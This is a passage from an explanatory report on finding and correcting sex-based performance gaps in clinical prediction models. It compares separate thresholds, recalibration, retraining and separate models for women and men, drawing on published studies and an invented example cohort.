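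The start date for these duties has been in dispute. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed regulating medical devices mainly through their own legislation instead of the Act's detailed requirements. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text before relying on either date. A hospital buying a model can make a completed table of results by sex a condition of the contract without waiting for these duties to begin.

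## What can be changed when a gap is found

The right fix depends on what causes the gap. Lowering the threshold for women does little good if the model ranks women poorly. If the only problem is that all women's scores are slightly too low, a hospital has no reason to retrain the model.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too low or too high in one sex | Recalibrate, or set a threshold for each sex | Improve ranking within a sex |
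| The model ranks patients less well in one sex | Add better predictors or more cases, or retrain | Guarantee equal error rates |
| Hospitals miss more events in one sex | Correct the records, then measure again | Improve the model by itself |
| The event is rarer in one sex and nothing else differs | Change the follow-up after a flag, if anything | Make a flag equally reliable in both sexes |

### A threshold for each sex

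In the cohort with women's scores shifted down by half a standard deviation, lowering the women's threshold by the same amount restores their sensitivity to 80% and their false positive rate to 10%, but the AUROC stays at 0.93.

If the model ranked women less well, with an AUROC of 0.80, a lower threshold could still raise their sensitivity to 80%. But under the bell-curve assumption, the hospital would flag 36% of women without the event, compared with 10% of men without the event.

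*KAISEN* uses synthetic data to compare setting a separate threshold for each group with recalibrating the model for each group. Separate thresholds narrowed the equalized-odds gap in all 48 test runs, by 0.285 on average (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.313). Recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 of the 48 runs. This fits the earlier result that accurate predicted risks usually produce unequal error rates. Separate thresholds also narrowed the gap in the ankle study by Hwang and colleagues.

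How well a threshold for women works depends on the data used to set it. If a hospital chose the score that catches 32 of its 40 female cases (80%), its sensitivity in future female patients could easily be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The hospital needs to test the new threshold on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

Another option is to lower the threshold for everyone. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* lowered a shared threshold one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did in every group. The paper presents this as an analytic exercise and does not recommend it as policy. In the invented cohort with correct risks, the shared threshold would have to fall from 15% to 6.2% to raise women's sensitivity from 65% to 80%. Per 1,000 men, this change would find ten more cases but produce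 96 more false positives.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each woman's predicted risk with one that fits the outcomes observed in women:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

In the invented cohort, a is −0.98 and b is 1, so a predicted risk of 40% becomes 20%. With 40 cases, the 95% margin of error for a is about ±0.39, so a woman whose corrected risk is 15% could have an actual risk of 11% to 21%. The correction is still much better than leaving her prediction at the original 32%. Estimating b as well, which corrects predictions that are too extreme, takes more cases.

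Some apparent miscalibration is only due to small sample size. Like expected calibration error, the integrated calibration index (the average distance between predicted risks and a smoothed curve of observed risks) tends to be too high in small groups. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) tests several corrections, of which Global Inversion generally worked best. The observed-to-expected ratio is less affected because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

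*Against reflexive recalibration* argues that analysts should find out why predictions are wrong before adjusting them. It describes how researchers recalibrated the Framingham heart disease model after it overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, without discussing the cause. The cause matters most when women's records are incomplete, because recalibration would then fit women's predicted risks to the recorded events and leave the predictions too low.

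A correction may also work less well in another cohort. According to *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating an American risk formula for Singapore improved its predictions across sex and ethnicity in one cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated formula still performed better than the original, but errors remained for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

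### When only prevalence differs

If PPV is lower in women only because the event is rarer, as in the original cohort, the hospital could keep the model unchanged and change what happens after a flag. Suppose flagged women have an inexpensive second test before any invasive procedure, with 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity and errors unrelated to the model's. Of the 128 flagged women, about 29 with the event and 19 without it would go on to the procedure, so 60% of those having the procedure would have the event. The second test would miss about three of the 32 cases the model had found. Flagged men might also benefit from the second test, and a hospital that offers it only to women should be able to explain why.

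What a new threshold can achieve also depends on the treatment that follows. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports treatment rates after ten Scottish hospitals introduced separate troponin limits for women and men. Among patients with heart damage, 15% of women and 34% of men had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and 16% of women and 26% of men started a statin. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because more of the women had damage from causes other than a blocked artery. But among patients whose heart attack was caused by a blockage, 35% of women and 57% of men had the procedure.

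### Retraining a pneumonia model

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tried to remove a sex gap by retraining. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a public dataset to build a neural network that detects pneumonia. They set aside 1,000 images for testing, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without from each sex. They trained the network five times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions.

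The original network had lower sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in women than in men. A simple shift in scores cannot explain this difference, and separate thresholds for women and men could not have fixed it.

The researchers filled every training batch with equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia, since 57% of the original training images came from men. They also used adversarial training, in which they attached a small network that predicts the patient's sex from the main network's internal features, and trained the main network to make that prediction fail. The aim was to stop the main network from relying on features linked to sex.

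| Gap (men minus women) | Before (95% interval) | After (95% interval) | Change (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.045 (+0.002 to +0.091) | +0.026 (−0.018 to +0.069) | −0.019 (−0.039 to +0.001) |
| Specificity | +0.073 (+0.006 to +0.145) | +0.025 (−0.054 to +0.099) | −0.048 (−0.099 to +0.003) |
| Sensitivity | +0.020 (−0.049 to +0.090) | +0.056 (−0.006 to +0.122) | +0.036 (−0.015 to +0.087) |

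The paper has no intervals for the changes in the gap, so those in the last column are estimates based on the published intervals for the change in all patients together. If a change is equally variable in women and men, the interval for the change in the gap is twice as wide as the one for all patients.

Before retraining, the confidence intervals for the gaps in AUROC and specificity both exclude zero. The evidence that retraining changed any of the three gaps is not firm. The narrowing in AUROC and specificity is close to significant, while the widening in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. After retraining, the intervals for all three gaps are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of 7 to 12 points in favour of men.

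The counts show who gained.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases found, of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False positives, of 250 without pneumonia | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The difference in false positives between women and men fell from 18 to 6, but mostly because men had eight more. Women had four fewer, and one more case was found among them. The AUROC gap narrowed for a better reason, since most of the change came from improvement in women, whose AUROC rose from 0.837 to 0.851. In men it fell slightly, from 0.882 to 0.878.

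Part of the change in error rates may come from the threshold, which the researchers lowered from 0.462 to 0.425 for the retrained network. They chose the new value by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity in separate validation data. The gap in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, changed little, from +0.046 before retraining to +0.040 after. At these thresholds, retraining mainly replaced a gap in one kind of error with a gap in the other.

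Half the test images showed pneumonia, far more than in most clinics. If 10% of patients had it, the retrained network would find four more cases per 1,000 men but also produce 29 more false positives. Haupt and colleagues suggest that missed cases may matter more in triage, and false positives more when a flag leads to antibiotics or admission, so they do not call the retrained network fairer for every purpose.

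They also tested the two changes separately. Balanced batches alone gave an AUROC gap of +0.027 (−0.018 to +0.073), and adversarial training alone gave +0.003 (−0.044 to +0.049). They conclude that adversarial training accounted for most of the effect. The intervals overlap too much to be sure, and the combination (+0.026) oddly did no better than balanced batches alone.

The cause of the original gap is also uncertain. In heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network, 64.7% of the activity was inside the lungs in men and 60.8% in women, a difference of 3.9 points (1.6 to 6.4). Breast shadows or body shape could explain this, but the researchers tested neither, and such heat maps are imprecise.

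### Other attempts at retraining

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares three remedies in models that predict whether people stay in treatment for opioid addiction. One reweights the training data, one builds a fairness goal into the training, and one adjusts thresholds afterwards. All three improved the fairness measures, but often by raising the false positive rate in one group or both, which a summary measure of fairness would not have shown.

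Gaps can sometimes be narrowed without making a model worse for any group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports smaller gaps by sex, age and race in chest X-ray models, with no loss of overall performance. For fluid around the lungs in White, Asian and Black women, for example, the share of missed cases fell in the groups compared, and the gaps in sensitivity and specificity roughly halved. However, the main measure was AUPRC, which also depends on how common each finding is in each group.

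More balanced training data may have little effect if imbalance did not cause the gap. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* describes training an electrocardiogram model on different mixes of women and men. On external data, AUROC ranged from 0.823 to 0.917 across these versions. The researchers call this preserved performance, although a range that wide could include a sizeable difference. Changing the inputs may not eliminate a gap either. In the heart failure models that Straw and colleagues rebuilt, other sets of inputs narrowed the sensitivity gap but did not close it.

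Developers often check that a remedy has not reduced overall performance by more than a set margin. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) recommends applying that margin to each group separately, so that a gain in one sex cannot hide a loss in the other.

### Separate models for women and men

A developer can also train one model on women and another on men. Each predictor can then have a different weight in each sex, but each model learns from fewer cases.

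*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports large gains from training separate models for women and men. The researchers used CT scans from 378 men and 159 women with an aneurysm. They classed an aneurysm as unstable if it ruptured or a surgeon repaired it, and 65 men and 36 women met this definition. They compared the separate models with a general model trained on both sexes, using five splits of the data that each held out about 20% of patients for testing. The abstract and text emphasise the highest AUROC for each model.

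| | Women, general model | Women, separate model | Men, general model | Men, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, best split | 0.838 | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.890 |
| AUROC, mean of five splits | 0.802 | 0.868 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| Accuracy, mean of five splits | 85.6% | 81.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% |

Averaging all five splits reduces the gain from 0.108 to 0.066 in women and from 0.115 to 0.102 in men. Accuracy did not improve similarly, and in women it was higher with the general model.

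The AUROCs for the general model and the separate models probably do not measure the same thing. All ten of the general model's values by sex can be reproduced by averaging sensitivity and specificity, using whole numbers of patients that also give the published accuracy. In one split, for example, correctly classifying 6 of 8 unstable women and 23 of 26 stable women gives an accuracy of 85.3% and an average of 0.817, both as published. The general model's values therefore seem to describe performance at a single threshold. The best values for the separate models are too high to be such averages, given those models' accuracies, so they appear to be true AUROCs.

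If the reconstructed counts are right, the general model correctly classified 71% of unstable aneurysms in both sexes, and 89% of stable ones in women and 72% in men. Under the bell-curve assumption, these rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.90 in women and 0.79 in men, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the separate models. The apparent gain from separate models disappears in women and shrinks to about 0.03 in men. Each test set included about seven women with unstable aneurysms, which gives a single AUROC in women a margin of error of about ±0.18, so the study cannot settle whether separate models are better or worse.

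Another difficulty is that the outcome partly reflects surgeons' decisions. Of the 36 unstable outcomes in women, 31 were repairs, and guidelines recommend repair at a diameter of 5.0 cm in women and 5.5 cm in men. A separate model for each sex could do better partly by learning the repair threshold for that sex. Adding sex as an input to the general model might have the same effect.

A larger comparison, presented in 2025 to OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, found no consistent gain. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus used Dutch general-practice records to predict hospital readmission within 30 days in 44,938 patients and dementia within five years in 30,985. The combined models could use sex as a predictor. Markus built the models with LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, and XGBoost, which combines many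 decision trees.

| AUROC | Men, combined | Men, separate | Women, combined | Women, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, LASSO | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Readmission, XGBoost | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| Dementia, LASSO | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| Dementia, XGBoost | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.828 |

The separate models did better in only two of the eight comparisons, by 0.003 and 0.004. The largest loss, 0.021, was for dementia, which only about 2% of patients developed. There are no confidence intervals, and differences this small could be due to chance. Markus also found that error rates differed more between the sexes with separate models, especially for dementia, and concludes that separate models are not fairer. But the larger differences may not mean the models are unfair, since models with correct risks can have unequal error rates when prevalence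 differs.

Separate models for women and men can also perform well on internal test data but poorly on new patients. *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* reports internal AUROCs of 0.95 or more for both separate and combined models of post-traumatic stress disorder. On external data, the women's XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.57 and found 3% of cases, while the combined one had an AUROC of 0.73 and found 68%. For fractures, *Introducing FREMML* also reports better results from the combined model.

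Separate equations for women and men are routine in heart medicine. *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease* describes one such formula, from the European SCORE2 family. Its developers estimated separate weights for each sex, using a short list of predictors chosen in advance, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Fitting a model with so few predictors requires far fewer cases than training a neural network or a model with hundreds of inputs.

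*When Personalization Harms* (2022) compares three ways of using group characteristics, such as sex and age group, in clinical models: adding each characteristic as an input, adding combinations such as "older women", and training a separate model for each combination. When there are few female cases, a developer can start with one model for both sexes that includes sex as an input, and let a predictor's weight differ by sex only where the data or earlier research support it.

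### Whether a model should use sex at all

The main argument for including sex is accuracy. If women and men with the same test results have different risks, a model that leaves out sex will be wrong about both. Gaur and colleagues note that the PanCan2b formula for lung cancer gives women a higher score than otherwise similar men. Its coefficient for sex is 0.60, which multiplies a woman's predicted odds by 1.8. This improves accuracy only if women in the clinic really have a higher risk than otherwise similar men.

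Overall AUROC can exaggerate how much sex contributes to a model. In *Predicting low muscle strength from routine fitness-monitoring data in hypertensive older adults*, removing sex as an input lowered overall AUROC from about 0.78 to 0.705. But sex alone had an AUROC of 0.660, so the drop may largely reflect poorer ranking of men against women. A developer should compare the model with and without sex as an input, using calibration and AUROC within each sex.

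Training a network to ignore sex has the opposite risk. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* warns that such methods come from settings where group membership carries no legitimate information, while in medicine it often does. Without information about sex, a model can predict too high a risk for the sex with fewer events, as COMPAS did for women.

The objection from equal treatment is that two people with identical results get different advice because one is a woman. This objection is strongest against a separate *risk* threshold, which requires one sex to be at greater risk before getting help, and weaker against using sex to estimate the risk. For example, surgeons repair aneurysms at a smaller diameter in women because women's aneurysms rupture more often and at smaller sizes. Using one diameter for everyone would mean accepting a higher risk of rupture in women.

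The two uses of sex can be hard to tell apart. In the invented cohort, flagging women at an uncorrected score of 32% and men at 15% flags the same patients as recalibrating the women's scores and using a 15% threshold for everyone, even though it looks like a double standard. A hospital that uses separate score thresholds should therefore state the actual risk each one represents.

Such characteristics are not all treated alike in medicine. Wang and colleagues point out that PREVENT, which has separate equations for each sex, does not use race. The choice to use sex but not race reflects a judgement about what each characteristic represents, as well as how much it improves prediction.

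American law does not ban sex as an input. But if a hospital adds sex to correct women's predicted risks, the model is subject to the federal duty to reduce the risk of discrimination in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), and the hospital should keep the results that justify the change. A government notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that this duty still applies after the court ruling of October 2025.

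For some patients, recorded sex is a poor guide to the biology the model relies on. A transgender woman who has taken hormones for years may fit neither the women's nor the men's equation well. Leaving sex out of the model does not solve this, because her prediction is then an average over women and men.

Staff could instead calculate the result twice, once as female and once as male. In the invented cohort, the sex entered changes whether the model flags a patient only if the uncorrected score is between 15% and 32%, which applies to about 6% of women and 7% of men. When the two results lead to different decisions, the doctor has to ask why sex matters to this prediction and whether the reason, such as hormones, anatomy or body size, applies to the patient.
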